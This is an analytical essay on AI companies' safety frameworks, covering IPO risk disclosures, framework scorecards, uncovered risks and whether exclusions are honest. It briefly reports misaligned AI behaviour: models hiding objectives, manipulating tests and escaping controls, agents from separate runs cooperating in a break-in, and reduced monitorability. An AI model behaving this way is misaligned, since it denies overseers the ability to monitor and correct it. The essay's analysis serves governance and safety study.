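On October 26, 2026, Anthropic published the prospectus for its planned initial public offering. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that about 94 of the document's roughly 300 pages describe threats to the business, including the possibility that AI poses "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity."

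The prospectus covers some of the same dangers as Anthropic's safety policy, but with a different emphasis.

| Subject | Anthropic's warning to investors | Anthropic's safety policy |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI | Models used inside the company could undermine its safety research or escape its controls | Expects to be able to argue strongly that its systems will not commit catastrophic sabotage, but gives no guarantee |
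| Measuring alignment | The company's ability to do this "may decline" as models get better at hiding their objectives | Warns that AI may become better at detecting and manipulating tests |
| Cyberattacks | People could use its models for malware, phishing and attacks on infrastructure | Has no separate threshold |
| Concentration of power | AI could concentrate power and wealth enough to destabilize the world order | Mentions the global balance of power in its threshold for automated research |

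The two documents are consistent. In the policy, Anthropic describes what it expects and what it plans to do, and in the prospectus it lists what could go wrong, usually without estimating how likely it is. Someone who read only the policy might be too reassured about misalignment, but the prospectus contains little about the safeguards Anthropic recommends.

Anthropic also warned investors that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. This matters to the public as well as shareholders, because a right to compensation is worth little if neither the company nor its insurers can pay.

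American securities law encourages long lists of warnings. People who buy shares in a public offering can sue if the company's registration statement contained a material falsehood or left out a material fact it needed to include. Good faith is usually not a defense for the company, so its lawyers have a strong reason to list every danger they can think of.

The length of the list is therefore weak evidence of how dangerous the company thinks its products are. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts 69,800 words of risk factors in Anthropic's filing, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. But the quantum computing company Quantinuum had 50,400 in its filing, and few people think quantum computers threaten human survival.

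Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down the danger by mentioning existential risk only briefly, treating alignment mostly as an ordinary business problem, and understating its willingness to pay for safety. A company selling shares has a reason to make a possible catastrophe sound like a routine risk, even if it has to disclose the possibility.

American courts have also found that a company can mislead investors by warning that a problem might happen when it already has. This may be one reason Anthropic told investors that its models had already become better at getting around some safety techniques.

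Safety disputes can also affect what a company must tell investors. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* notes that OpenAI was preparing a share offering when Florida sued, and would have to disclose the suit in its filing.

Securities law protects people who buy a company's shares. If Anthropic left an important risk out of its IPO filing and its share price fell, investors could sue for their losses, but a town that lost its water supply in a cyberattack could not use the same law. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, argues that AI needs a second prospectus covering the risks to everyone else. It would need its own rules on who could sue over a false or missing warning, or companies could make it as vague as they liked.

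## Which risks fall outside every framework?

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta set no threshold for mass job loss, intimate-image abuse, harm to users in conversation, or a gradual loss of human influence. Criminal law, employment law and the companies' own usage policies deal with parts of these risks. No one is clearly responsible for a few other risks, such as failures involving AI agents from many companies.

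### How well do the frameworks identify risks?

The most detailed evidence comes from Stelling and colleagues, who graded the twelve frameworks for SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates how AI companies manage risk. They took their 65 weighted criteria from established practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scored 0% on a criterion it did not mention, 50% if it dealt with the criterion but left important gaps, and 100% if it met the highest standard. They gave lower scores for tentative wording, such as "we may consider," than for firm commitments, such as "we will."

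The overall scores ran from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. The table adds the results on known and unknown risks.

| Company | Overall score | Covers known risks | Explains what it excludes | Looks for unknown risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 75% | 50% | 0% |
| G42 | 24% | 25% | 25% | 7% |
| Meta | 21% | 25% | 10% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 75% | 10% | 0% |
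| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Amazon | 18% | 25% | 0% | 10% |
| xAI | 16% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 25% | 10% | 7% |
| Magic | 11% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Naver | 10% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Cohere | 8% | 10% | 10% | 0% |

Most companies tracked two to four kinds of risk, and few explained why they had left others out. Cohere did say that it excluded nuclear weapons and self-replicating AI because research on the likelihood of these dangers was too immature. OpenAI and Meta published criteria for including a risk but did not say which criterion each excluded risk failed.

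Scores are lowest in the last column. Nine companies scored zero in the detailed results (eight according to the main text), and the other three only hinted that their testers might come across something new. OpenAI did better in the first version of its framework, where it set up a team to find new categories of risk and warned that its list was "almost certainly not exhaustive."

The scores have limits. Stelling and colleagues read only the frameworks, so a company that searches for new risks without promising to do so would score zero. They also measured whether a commitment existed, not its quality. SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework. The Anthropic score is for version 2.2 of its framework, which the company has since replaced.

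Anthropic's current policy requires its risk reports to give the criteria for choosing which catastrophic risks to assess. The first report, published in February 2026, covers them in an appendix. This should help readers understand the exclusions, but the requirement does not oblige the company to look for risks that nobody has thought of yet.

In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that current methods across the field rely on selective testing and on undocumented assumptions about which risks matter. They want assessors to borrow from nuclear power and aerospace, where engineers try to work through all the ways a system could fail before deciding which ones to guard against.

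Governments and scientists have also drawn up broader lists. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), covers eight groups of risk. Company frameworks commonly set thresholds for three of them: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Google DeepMind also sets a threshold for a fourth group, manipulation. The remaining four are criminal uses of AI-generated content, unreliable systems, effects on jobs, and risks to human autonomy. The report also notes that frameworks put less emphasis on harms such as unlawful surveillance and non-consensual intimate images.

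Even this list is narrower than the 2025 edition's, which also covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. Bengio and colleagues dropped these to focus on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. They hope that other bodies, including a United Nations scientific panel, will cover the rest.

### Eight risks and who covers them

The next table shows how the company frameworks, the laws on catastrophic or systemic AI risk, and other rules treat eight risks. Europe's code of practice appears several times because it gives examples of further risks that signatories should consider, though it sets no thresholds for them.

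| Risk | Company frameworks | AI safety laws and codes | Other rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to users in conversation | Absent | Separate deaths do not add up in California or New York | Chatbot laws, lawsuits, rules for model behavior |
| Intimate-image abuse | Absent | An example in the European code | Criminal law, usage policies |
| Surveillance and other lawful government use | Absent | California excludes lawful federal activity, and Europe exempts national security | Usage policies, contracts, constitutional rights |
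| Concentration of power | Named by Anthropic, with no measure of power | An example in the European code | Competition law, constitutions |
| Gradual loss of human influence | Absent | Not named, though Europe's definition might include it | None aimed at it |
| Mass job loss | Absent | Absent in the US state laws | Employment law, unemployment benefits |
| Failures among many agents | No threshold of its own | No specific rule in the US state laws | Rules for some markets, such as stock exchanges |
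| Harm to AI systems | Absent | Absent | A few voluntary measures |

### Harm to individual people

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. It had some 800 million weekly users at the time, so this was about 1.2 million people. Most of them would have been in distress even without a chatbot. But if the model gave a dangerous answer to one in 10,000 of them, 120 people would receive one every week.

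OpenAI tests its models for such answers before release, but these tests are not part of the Preparedness Framework, so a bad result does not trigger the framework's rules on withholding a model. The US state laws on catastrophic risk don't cover this risk either, because they count only deaths from a single incident.

Other laws cover some of these risks. Since January 2026, California has required companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and people injured by a violation can sue. Several states are suing OpenAI under consumer-protection law. But lawsuits usually come after someone has been hurt, whereas a framework is supposed to make the company act beforehand.

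Some people use AI to make fake nude pictures of others, often classmates or former partners. Bengio and colleagues describe this harm as well documented, but say systematic data on how common and severe it is remains limited.

Criminal law covers sexual deepfakes better than any framework does. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish one without consent, and requires online platforms to remove it within 48 hours of a valid request. Britain has also made it a crime to create one. The major AI companies forbid sexual deepfakes in their usage policies.

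These laws mostly punish the person who makes or shares the picture and put less pressure on the company whose model made it easy to create. In January 2026, regulators in several countries opened investigations after people used xAI's chatbot, Grok, to produce large numbers of sexualized images of real people. xAI's safety framework covered weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, so it did not require the company to test for this before release.

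### Surveillance and other lawful government use

Governments have always been able to read some people's messages, but they needed staff to do it. Suppose a government wants to read every message sent by 10 million people, who each send 50 a day. If one official can read 2,000 messages a day, the job takes 250,000 officials. A few engineers with a language model and enough computing power could do the same work.

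The misuse thresholds in company frameworks cover weapons and cyberattacks, so they would not apply here. Safeguards against misuse also tend to assume that the user is breaking the rules, but in this case the user may be a ministry with a valid contract and a law that permits the program.

Usage policies offer some protection. Anthropic and OpenAI both restrict the use of their models for surveillance, but a company can change its policy or grant exceptions. Since 2024, Anthropic has allowed selected government agencies to use its models for legally authorized analysis of foreign intelligence, which its general policy would otherwise restrict. A government can also build its own system from a model with published weights, and then no one can enforce a usage policy in practice.

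Europe's AI Act bans some practices, including most live facial recognition by police in public places and building facial recognition databases from pictures collected indiscriminately from the internet. But the Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defense or national security purposes, and California's law does not count harm from lawful federal activity. In these cases, citizens would have to rely on courts and constitutional rights, which protect people much better in some countries than in others.

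### Concentration of power

A small group could use AI to gain power that nobody else can check. The group might be the leaders of a company whose AI does most of the world's research, or a government that no longer needs soldiers and civil servants to cooperate.

Anthropic's framework comes closest to covering this risk. Its threshold for automated research mentions "rapid disruptions to the global balance of power," and the controls it recommends at that threshold extend to the chief executive.

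The frameworks only partly cover the risk of concentrated power. Anthropic's threshold is based on the pace of AI research, not on how much power anyone holds, so a company or state could gain a great deal of power with models below it. The non-binding recommendation about insiders concerns catastrophic harm, and a chief executive could become enormously powerful without causing any.

The policy's internal checks are also weaker for the chief executive. Anthropic's staff can report breaches anonymously. At least one board member must receive any report about the Responsible Scaling Officer, but the policy has no equivalent rule for reports about the chief executive. The board does get quarterly updates on all breach reports, and a separate trust must approve the outside experts who review the company's risk reports.

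Anthropic discusses the broader subject in its *Public Benefit Report* (2026), which has chapters on democracy, global stability and whether everyone shares in the benefits of AI. The company plans to publish the report every year and accepts that it can succeed in some areas only by working with others. The report describes progress, so it does not define how much concentration of power would be too much.

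Competition authorities can break up a company or block a merger, but they look mainly at markets and prices. A company could comply with competition law and still have more influence over a government than voters do.

### Gradual loss of human influence and mass job loss

People could also lose control of their institutions without anyone seizing power. Suppose a finance ministry starts using AI to draft its budget. In the first year, officials rewrite a third of the draft. By the tenth year they change almost nothing, because the AI's version is usually better and nobody on the staff remembers how to write a budget. If courts, banks and newspapers come to rely on AI in the same way, people may still hold the formal power to decide but have little practical ability to use it.

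Anthropic's misalignment threshold would not apply, because it concerns AI systems that could carry out sabotage, and in this scenario every system does what its owner wants. The harm might meet OpenAI's requirement that a risk be sudden or irreversible, since lost skills and institutions can be very hard to rebuild. But OpenAI also requires that a risk be measurable, and there is no agreed test for how much influence people still have. Bengio and colleagues devote a chapter to human autonomy, which at least brings the subject to governments' attention.

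California's $1 billion threshold covers only damage to property or loss of property, so lost wages don't count toward it. If a million people lost jobs that paid $50,000 a year, the threshold would exclude all $50 billion of their lost annual wages. Anthropic's August risk report discusses automated research as a threat to the balance of power and to human control, but not to employment.

Existing employment law gives workers replaced by AI a little help. In the United States, for example, a large employer must normally give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff. This duty falls on the employer, not on the AI's developer. Unemployment benefits help people between jobs, but legislators did not design them for a time when a whole profession might disappear.

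It is also debatable whether mass automation belongs in a safety framework. A nerve agent attack has no upside, but people disagree about whether mass automation would be a disaster or, with the right taxes and benefits, a great gain.

### Failures among many agents

Several AI agents can each behave sensibly and still cause a disaster together. For example, 500 hospitals might each use 100 vials of a drug a week and have an agent manage their orders. The manufacturer has 60,000 spare vials. After a news report about a possible shortage, each agent orders an extra two weeks' supply as a precaution. The extra orders total 100,000 vials, so the agents cause the shortage they were trying to avoid, and some patients go without the drug.

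A test of any one of these agents would find nothing wrong. If the hospitals used models from five different companies, each company could truthfully say that its model had not caused the shortage.

Frameworks cover some group behavior among agents inside one company. OpenAI now monitors agents in testing, after agents from separate runs worked together in the Hugging Face break-in, and METR has studied whether groups of agents could operate unnoticed at four companies. But no framework discussed here sets a threshold for interactions between different companies' agents in the outside world.

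American stock exchanges halt trading for 15 minutes if the main share index falls 7% in a day. The rule works without anyone deciding which trader or trading program was at fault. Hospital supply chains and most other places where agents are starting to work have no such general rule.

### Harm to AI systems themselves

Nobody knows whether AI systems can have experiences that matter morally. Some philosophers and scientists think that current or near-future systems might, while others think that people who believe this are mistaking human-like text for human-like feeling. If AI systems can suffer, the amount of suffering could be vast, because a company can run millions of copies of a model at once.

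No company framework treats possible harm to AI systems themselves as a risk to manage. Outside its framework, Anthropic voluntarily lets some of its models end abusive conversations and has promised to preserve the weights of the models it releases. The law offers nothing comparable, and Idaho and Utah have passed laws that rule out legal personhood for AI. The European code of practice includes "non-human welfare" among its examples of things at risk, but the phrase most naturally means animals.

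Safety work could conflict with a model's welfare. Evaluators deceive models, threaten them with replacement and try thousands of times to make them misbehave. These tests protect people, and a company should not drop them because of a speculative concern. But if models turned out to be capable of suffering, tests that the frameworks require would cause some of it.

### Why the same risks keep falling outside

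These risks have little in common as subjects, but companies and lawmakers leave them out for much the same reasons.

Many of the harms are spread across separate incidents, so they never meet the state laws' single-incident test. A single fake photograph, for example, will rarely cause the thousands of deaths that a company looks for. Other harms are slow, which gives a company reason to think that someone will have time to respond. Some harms are lawful, and a company that blocks a legal government program is overruling elected officials.

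Some risks are also left out because they are hard to measure. A laboratory can test whether a model helps a novice make a toxin, but it has no equivalent test for whether a country is becoming less democratic. And when many parties contribute to a harm, each can blame the others. For example, one company that refused to automate office work would lose customers and save very few jobs.

Frameworks also leave out some risks because of how thresholds work. A threshold is useful when a model gains a dangerous new ability, because the company can add safeguards before anyone uses it. But for years models have been able to make fake nudes, flatter lonely people and summarize private messages. The danger now depends mostly on how many people use these abilities and for what, so testing for them again would add little. A company would need to track use instead, for example by counting harmful conversations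 each month.

### Should frameworks cover more?

There is a good case for a policy as narrow as Anthropic's. A framework can lead a company to delay a model worth billions of dollars. If dozens of harms could trigger a delay, the company would either delay models constantly or, more likely, define each trigger so loosely that none mattered.

The companies also still have much work to do on the risks they already list. Stelling and colleagues gave a median score of 6% for measures against loss of control, which some researchers regard as one of the gravest dangers. If a safety team cannot yet handle that problem, making it responsible for unemployment too would not obviously improve its work.

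Voters may also reasonably not want Anthropic or OpenAI to decide how many job losses are too many, or which lawful police powers go too far. Unlike companies, legislatures can raise taxes, pay benefits and change the law.

The main weakness in this case is the assumption that someone else will deal with what the framework leaves out. That is true for intimate images, but not clearly true for the hospital agents or the finance ministry. Also, only companies can see how people use their models, so a legislature may not learn about a slow harm until the company reports it.

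A framework that covers only a few risks can fail to control even those, because risks affect each other. Anthropic's August risk report leaves cyberattacks out of its core threat models. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, calls this odd. He understands the argument that cyberattacks are not catastrophic enough on their own, but thinks that in practice a company has to deal with them. For instance, someone who wants to steal a dangerous model will probably start by breaking into a computer.

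Narrow definitions also spread from one document to another. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), its proposal for legislation, would apply to developers that train large models and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The spending test would cover some well-funded start-ups that California's law does not. But Anthropic recommends a definition of catastrophic risk similar to California's, so Congress could adopt the whole proposal and still leave most of these eight risks uncovered.

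A company could reserve its rules on delay for a few catastrophic dangers and take on lighter duties for other risks: searching for new ones, explaining each exclusion, and publishing regular figures on harms such as dangerous health advice. OpenAI already promises to study some risks for which it has no threshold, and Google DeepMind has lower thresholds for some less severe harms. While it is easy to defend having only a few risks that can stop a model, it is much harder to defend a narrow search, because searching is far less burdensome than a delay and a company cannot judge how serious a risk is until it has looked.

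## Are the exclusions honest or evasive?

Some exclusions are honest, some look evasive, and most are a mixture. Anthropic explained at length why it withdrew its promise to pause, but it narrowed its protection against insiders by changing a footnote. An accurate exclusion can still mislead people who notice the promise but miss the limit.

### The case for admitting limits

GovAI argues that Anthropic had three options once it doubted its promise to pause. It could keep the promise and fall behind its rivals. It could leave the promise in the text and use an escape clause when the time came, which would give it an incentive to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could withdraw the promise openly and explain why, which is the option GovAI prefers.

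A strict promise can also distort the evidence. Under the old policy, a model that crossed a threshold could force Anthropic to build very costly safeguards or stop, so the company had an incentive not to find that a model had crossed one. If a test result were ambiguous and the more alarming reading would cost the company $1 billion, the staff interpreting it would be under great pressure to choose the milder reading. A company that has promised only to report what it finds would lose much less money by publishing the alarming one.

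Detailed promises may also turn out to be the wrong ones. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma," in which governments that act too early may lock in measures that don't work, while those that wait may leave people unprotected. Companies have the same problem. A company that had committed in 2023 to a fixed list of controls for 2026 models would largely have been guessing.

The people who introduced these policies were open about their limits from the start. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) warns that voluntary commitments would probably not be enough to contain the risks of AI, and presents the policies as a first step that companies could take themselves. Such admissions are useful to governments. If a company admits it can't keep out the best state hackers, a government can decide whether to help it or restrict its models. A government has no reason to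 do either if the company claims its security is adequate.

### The case that frameworks hide the hard problems

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for its warnings about superintelligence, published the fullest statement of the opposite view. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, reviews five frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, dated between December 2023 and March 2025. The three write for themselves, not the whole institute.

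Their argument starts from the claim that nobody knows how badly AI development could go. Engineers building a bridge know that its collapse could kill many people, but not a billion. AI developers themselves discuss human extinction. They can list the dangers they foresee, but the list will be incomplete, because a very capable system may cause harm in ways no human would have thought of.

Collman and colleagues compare this to crossing a minefield. A careful person avoids the mines they can detect, gets better at detection, and allows for the mines they can't yet detect. Most frameworks attempt the first, and some companies do useful research on detection, but Collman and colleagues found almost no allowance for undetected dangers.

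They want each company to estimate the chance that it has failed to foresee a dangerous ability, the chance that its tests will miss one, the chance that its safeguards will fail, and the risk that remains after all this. A simple example with invented numbers shows what such an estimate would add. Suppose a company thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model has a dangerous ability, and its tests would detect that ability 80% of the time. If the tests find nothing, the chance that the model has the ability anyway is

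(0.20 × 0.20) / (0.20 × 0.20 + 0.80) ≈ 4.8%

This assumes the tests never raise a false alarm. The company could truthfully announce that its tests had found nothing. Collman and colleagues would want it to publish the 4.8% as well, and to say whether it considers that much risk acceptable.

Much of their evidence comes from the companies' wording. Google DeepMind, for instance, described safeguards for models that "pose" risks of severe harm, but it can apply them only to models that it *assesses* as posing such risks, and its assessment may be wrong. Each such omission is small, but together they make the companies' judgments sound like facts.

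The authors also object to how Anthropic treated persuasion. Its March 2025 policy left out highly persuasive AI because the company considered the ability "not yet sufficiently understood to include in our current commitments." The same policy called for a compelling case that no unexamined threat posed a substantial risk. Anthropic could hardly make that case about an ability it did not understand. Small risks can also add up. If a company leaves out 20 independent threats that each have a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 9.5%.

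One objection is that the companies would have to make the numbers up. Collman and colleagues reply that even a rough guess is useful, because a 20% chance of disaster calls for very different decisions than a 0.2% chance. They point out that NASA often publishes its estimates of catastrophic failure. But NASA can test an engine many times, and nobody has a record of AI catastrophes to learn from. A published figure of 2% could give people more confidence than it deserves. Still, readers would learn more from a wide range with an explanation than from a phrase like "very unlikely," which one person may take to mean 1 in 20 and another 1 in 10,000.

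The authors expect honest estimates to be damning because they believe disaster is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superintelligence with today's understanding. A reader can reject that forecast and still accept that a company should say how much risk it is willing to impose on other people.

### How the argument fares against the 2026 texts

All five companies have published newer frameworks since the versions that Collman and colleagues reviewed, and these answer some of the criticisms.

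| Criticism | What has changed | Does it still apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Companies treat a test result as the most a model can do | OpenAI calls a one-time test a lower bound, and Anthropic warns that models may manipulate tests | Much less |
| Companies treat automated AI research mainly as a misuse risk | Google DeepMind requires safeguards for its own high-risk use of such models | Less |
| Companies don't weigh total risk against benefits | Anthropic must assess the risk that remains and explain whether the benefits justify it | Less for Anthropic |
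| Companies give no probabilities | Anthropic must assess risk, but its policy doesn't ask for a figure | Yes |
| Companies make no allowance for unknown dangers | Anthropic must explain how it chose which risks to assess | Mostly |

Anthropic's record of policy updates describes the company's risk reports as documents that "quantify risk across all our deployed models." The policy itself requires only an analysis of the remaining absolute risk, which the company can give entirely in words.

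Anthropic has become less open about persuasion. In its 2025 policy, the company acknowledged that it had left persuasion out and gave a reason, though a weak one. The current policy omits persuasion without comment. The company's legal framework covers manipulation, but someone who reads only the voluntary policy won't learn that Anthropic once thought the risk worth mentioning.

OpenAI's record is also mixed. In its 2023 framework, it promised to keep searching for unknown risks. Collman and colleagues welcomed the promise but objected that a danger can cause harm before anyone identifies it. OpenAI dropped the promise in 2025.

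But OpenAI has become more careful about abilities that its tests might miss. Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (2026) explains that when GPT-6 Astra refused a dangerous task in capability tests, OpenAI assumed the model could have completed it and counted the refusal as a success. This makes OpenAI more likely to overestimate the model than to underestimate it.

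Martino Lena considers that choice defensible but wants companies to label such choices as value judgments. The same system card reports that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor. OpenAI released the model anyway, relied mainly on the model's alignment, and said it would not accept any further loss of monitorability. Better measurements could show how much monitorability had been lost, but not how much loss is acceptable. Martino Lena proposes that the EU's AI Office keep a public list of the points at which developers make such judgments, so that outsiders can compare and challenge them.

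The companies now admit much more uncertainty than they did in the texts Collman and colleagues reviewed. They still rarely say how much risk they would accept, and that was the more important half of the criticism.

### Six tests for an exclusion

A reader can't see why a company excluded something, but can ask six questions about how it did so:

- Does the author give a reason that other people can dispute?
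- Does the author name someone else who handles the risk?
- Did the author make the exclusion before needing it?
- Does the exclusion cost the author anything?
- Can outsiders check it later?
- Is it as prominent as the promise it limits?

The timing of an exclusion and any sacrifice it involves are the hardest to fake, whereas any competent lawyer can supply a reason. But an honest exclusion can fail some of these tests. If a risk is negligible, leaving it out requires no sacrifice and nobody else needs to handle it.

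The table applies the tests to five cases. The testing case is about Anthropic's current policy, which has no rule on how to contain tests of unreleased models.

| Test | Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause | OpenAI drops persuasion | Anthropic excludes more insiders | Anthropic has no rule for containing tests | METR describes its own compromises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a reason | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Yes |
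| Names who handles the risk | Partly | Yes | No | No | No |
| Made before it was needed | Narrowly | Unclear | By eight days | As far as the company knew | Yes |
| Costs the author something | Partly | No | No | No | Yes |
| Outsiders can check it | Partly | Partly | No | Only after an incident | Partly |
| As prominent as the promise | Yes | Yes | No | No | Mostly |

Anthropic was more candid when it withdrew its promise to pause than when it made the promise. The old policy stated the promise prominently but put the exception in a footnote. GovAI notes that the 2023 version of the exception applied only in an "extreme emergency," for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. A later version was much broader, and let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protections.

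Some Anthropic staff may have made the problem worse. A reader commenting on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky's defense of the change, wrote that Anthropic employees had said "on more than a dozen occasions" that the policy bound the company. Karnofsky can't settle what the company originally meant because, as Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he was not at Anthropic when it made the commitments.

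Critics should meet the same standards. After the withdrawal, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, said he had been right to call the policy empty. A reader in the online discussion of Mowshowitz's essay asked where Yudkowsky had said so in advance. Before the withdrawal, *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit* had already called the company's presentation misleading because the policy did not strictly require a pause. Its author did not expect Anthropic to pause and wait for sufficient safeguards.

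OpenAI was open about dropping persuasion, but critics could not properly challenge the decision without knowing which criterion persuasion had failed. The change also ended OpenAI's duty to test for persuasion.

The insider exclusion is weakest on timing and prominence. Anthropic made the change by amending a footnote eight days before it first activated the affected standard, and called it a "minor revision." But the company listed the change on its website and explained it in the changelog, so anyone could dispute the reasoning.

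Anthropic's policy fails most of the tests on containment because it doesn't mention the subject. The company behaved much better after the incidents. Its disclosures were embarrassing and helped draw regulators' attention, so they easily pass the test of whether a company disclosed something against its own interests.

METR does best, mainly because it had the most to lose by being frank. It admitted leaving some unflattering claims about the companies out of its 2026 report, and that admission gave readers a reason to trust the report less. METR was similarly open in its 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report, where it tried to mark each conclusion that depended on evidence the public could not see. It fails only one test outright, because it names nobody else who could provide the accountability its pilot lacked.

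### What the texts show about motive

The texts show much less about motive than about timing. Anthropic narrowed the insider rule shortly before applying it, which is some evidence of evasion, but how much depends on how often honest companies do the same. Nobody has measured this, but to illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the chance of narrowing a rule just before it applies is 80% for an evasive company and 50% for an honest one. Someone who began undecided and saw this happen twice would then put the chance of evasion at about 72%. If the chance for an honest company is 70%, the figure falls to 57%.

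Collman and colleagues suspect a motive, arguing that companies are under pressure not to estimate total risk honestly because the estimate would discourage investors and lead politicians to ask whether these companies should exist. But they concede that they can only guess what mixture of honest mistakes, habit, wishful thinking and calculation explains any particular gap.

Anthropic's treatment of outside testers shows how hard it is to infer a company's intentions from its decisions. According to Martino Lena, the company did not give the UK AI Security Institute access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before the model's release. A few days later, it committed to embedded outside evaluators. Lena thinks good faith, commercial judgment or outside pressure could explain either decision, and argues that regulators should not have to rely on a company's good intentions.

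A company's motive for an exclusion may not matter much to people who depend on the safeguard. A model stolen by an insider is equally dangerous whether the company excluded insider threats cynically or after careful thought. Motive matters more for predicting what the company will do next, and its past conduct is better evidence of that than the wording of its framework.

### Have companies kept their earlier promises?

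AI companies have kept some of their promises. In July 2023, leading companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, including safety research, rewards for people who report flaws, and testing by mock attackers before release. A year later, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* described their adherence as patchy.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* gives a more systematic answer by breaking eight commitments into 30 indicators and scoring the 16 companies that had signed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 52%. The companies did worst on the security of model weights, averaging 17%.

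The researchers could score only what each company had disclosed, so these scores do not mean that the companies broke half their promises. A company that protected its weights well but said nothing about it would get the same low score as one that did nothing. Some secrecy about security is sensible, but a company can usually confirm that it has a safeguard without explaining how to defeat it. If a company publishes no evidence that it kept a promise, the public can't tell whether it did.

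Anthropic's review of its first year under its policy is more revealing. The company found that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had lacked basic methods for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step. It had replaced some of the autonomy tests named in the policy without updating the text. In one area, it had not designed its tests to show the policy's required safety margin, which was meant to cover a sixfold increase in scale. Anthropic judged that none of this had created more than minimal risk.

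Anthropic volunteered this information, which counts in its favor. But it resolved several of the problems by loosening the rules. It doubled the interval between tests and replaced the sixfold margin with a general requirement to estimate how a model's abilities might grow. Both changes may have been sensible, since the company said nobody could yet calculate such margins with confidence, but they also made it easier for the company to comply without doing more.

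Well before 2026, Anthropic dropped another commitment, which it had made in its original policy, to "manage our plans and finances to support a pause" in training if one became necessary. Collman and colleagues found that the revised policy omitted this promise and that no other company had made a similar one. A company needs to prepare for the cost of a long pause, so the deletion was an early sign that one had become less likely.

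### The summer 2026 grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the most recent broad comparison of what companies promise and do. The institute collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026, from public documents and a survey that five of them answered. It grouped the evidence under 37 indicators in six areas, including safety frameworks.

Seven outside experts then gave the companies letter grades, though not every expert graded every area. They judged companies against fixed standards and decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades for each area, then averaged the area grades to get an overall grade.

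| Company | Has published a framework | Grade for safety frameworks | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | C | C |
| Meta | Yes | C- | D+ |
| xAI | Yes | D | F |
| Z.ai | No | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | D- | D- |
| DeepSeek | No | F | F |
| Mistral | No | F | F |

In one place, the institute's text gives OpenAI's overall grade as C+, but the company's score of 2.28 is just below the 2.3 for a C+ on the institute's scale.

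The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board." Yet Anthropic received the best grade for its framework. The reviewers credited its detailed thresholds, its named officer and its provisions for outside review, so the grade reflects much more than whether the company keeps its promises. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have no framework but avoided an F, partly because they have dedicated safety teams.

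The institute is frank about the weaknesses of its method. It relies on what companies choose to publish, can't verify most of their claims, and has to assume that official reports are true. It often can't distinguish a company with poor practices from one that discloses little. It also admits that the reviewers' backgrounds affect their judgments.

The design has other limits. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the experts disagreed. A B- could be the average of two B-'s or of an A and a C-. The institute is an advocacy group, and although it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest, some had taken public positions on these companies. One leads Encode, whose general counsel disputed OpenAI's reading of its own framework in the GPT-5.3-Codex case. The grades also came before the testing incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that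 summer and before Anthropic's delay in November.

Grades like these can also discourage honesty. OpenAI told the institute that outside testing of its model had finished only "after some period of broad internal use." It was the only company to disclose how its outside tests related to internal use, and the institute responded by recommending that it assess those risks earlier. The recommendation is sound, but the other companies may have done the same or worse and avoided the criticism by saying nothing. An index could correct for this by grading companies that won't answer lower than those that admit a fault.

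## What may a reader conclude from a framework?

A reader may conclude that a company has accepted certain duties, mostly to test, report and explain. A reader can rarely conclude that a model is safe, or that the company would stop if it were not. The duties are easy to misjudge because companies mix them with forecasts, aims and advice to the rest of the industry. Anthropic's current policy, version 3.4, is a good document to practice on because it is only 21 pages long and its promises vary widely in strength.

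### How strong is each verb?

The table ranks four phrases that Anthropic uses, by how much each tells a reader about what will happen.

| Phrase | Example | What Anthropic offers | What would count as a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We will" | "We will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months." | An act | Letting seven months pass between reports |
| "We expect" | "We expect to continuously meet the criteria" (on basic chemical and biological weapons) | A forecast | Publishing a forecast that the company did not believe |
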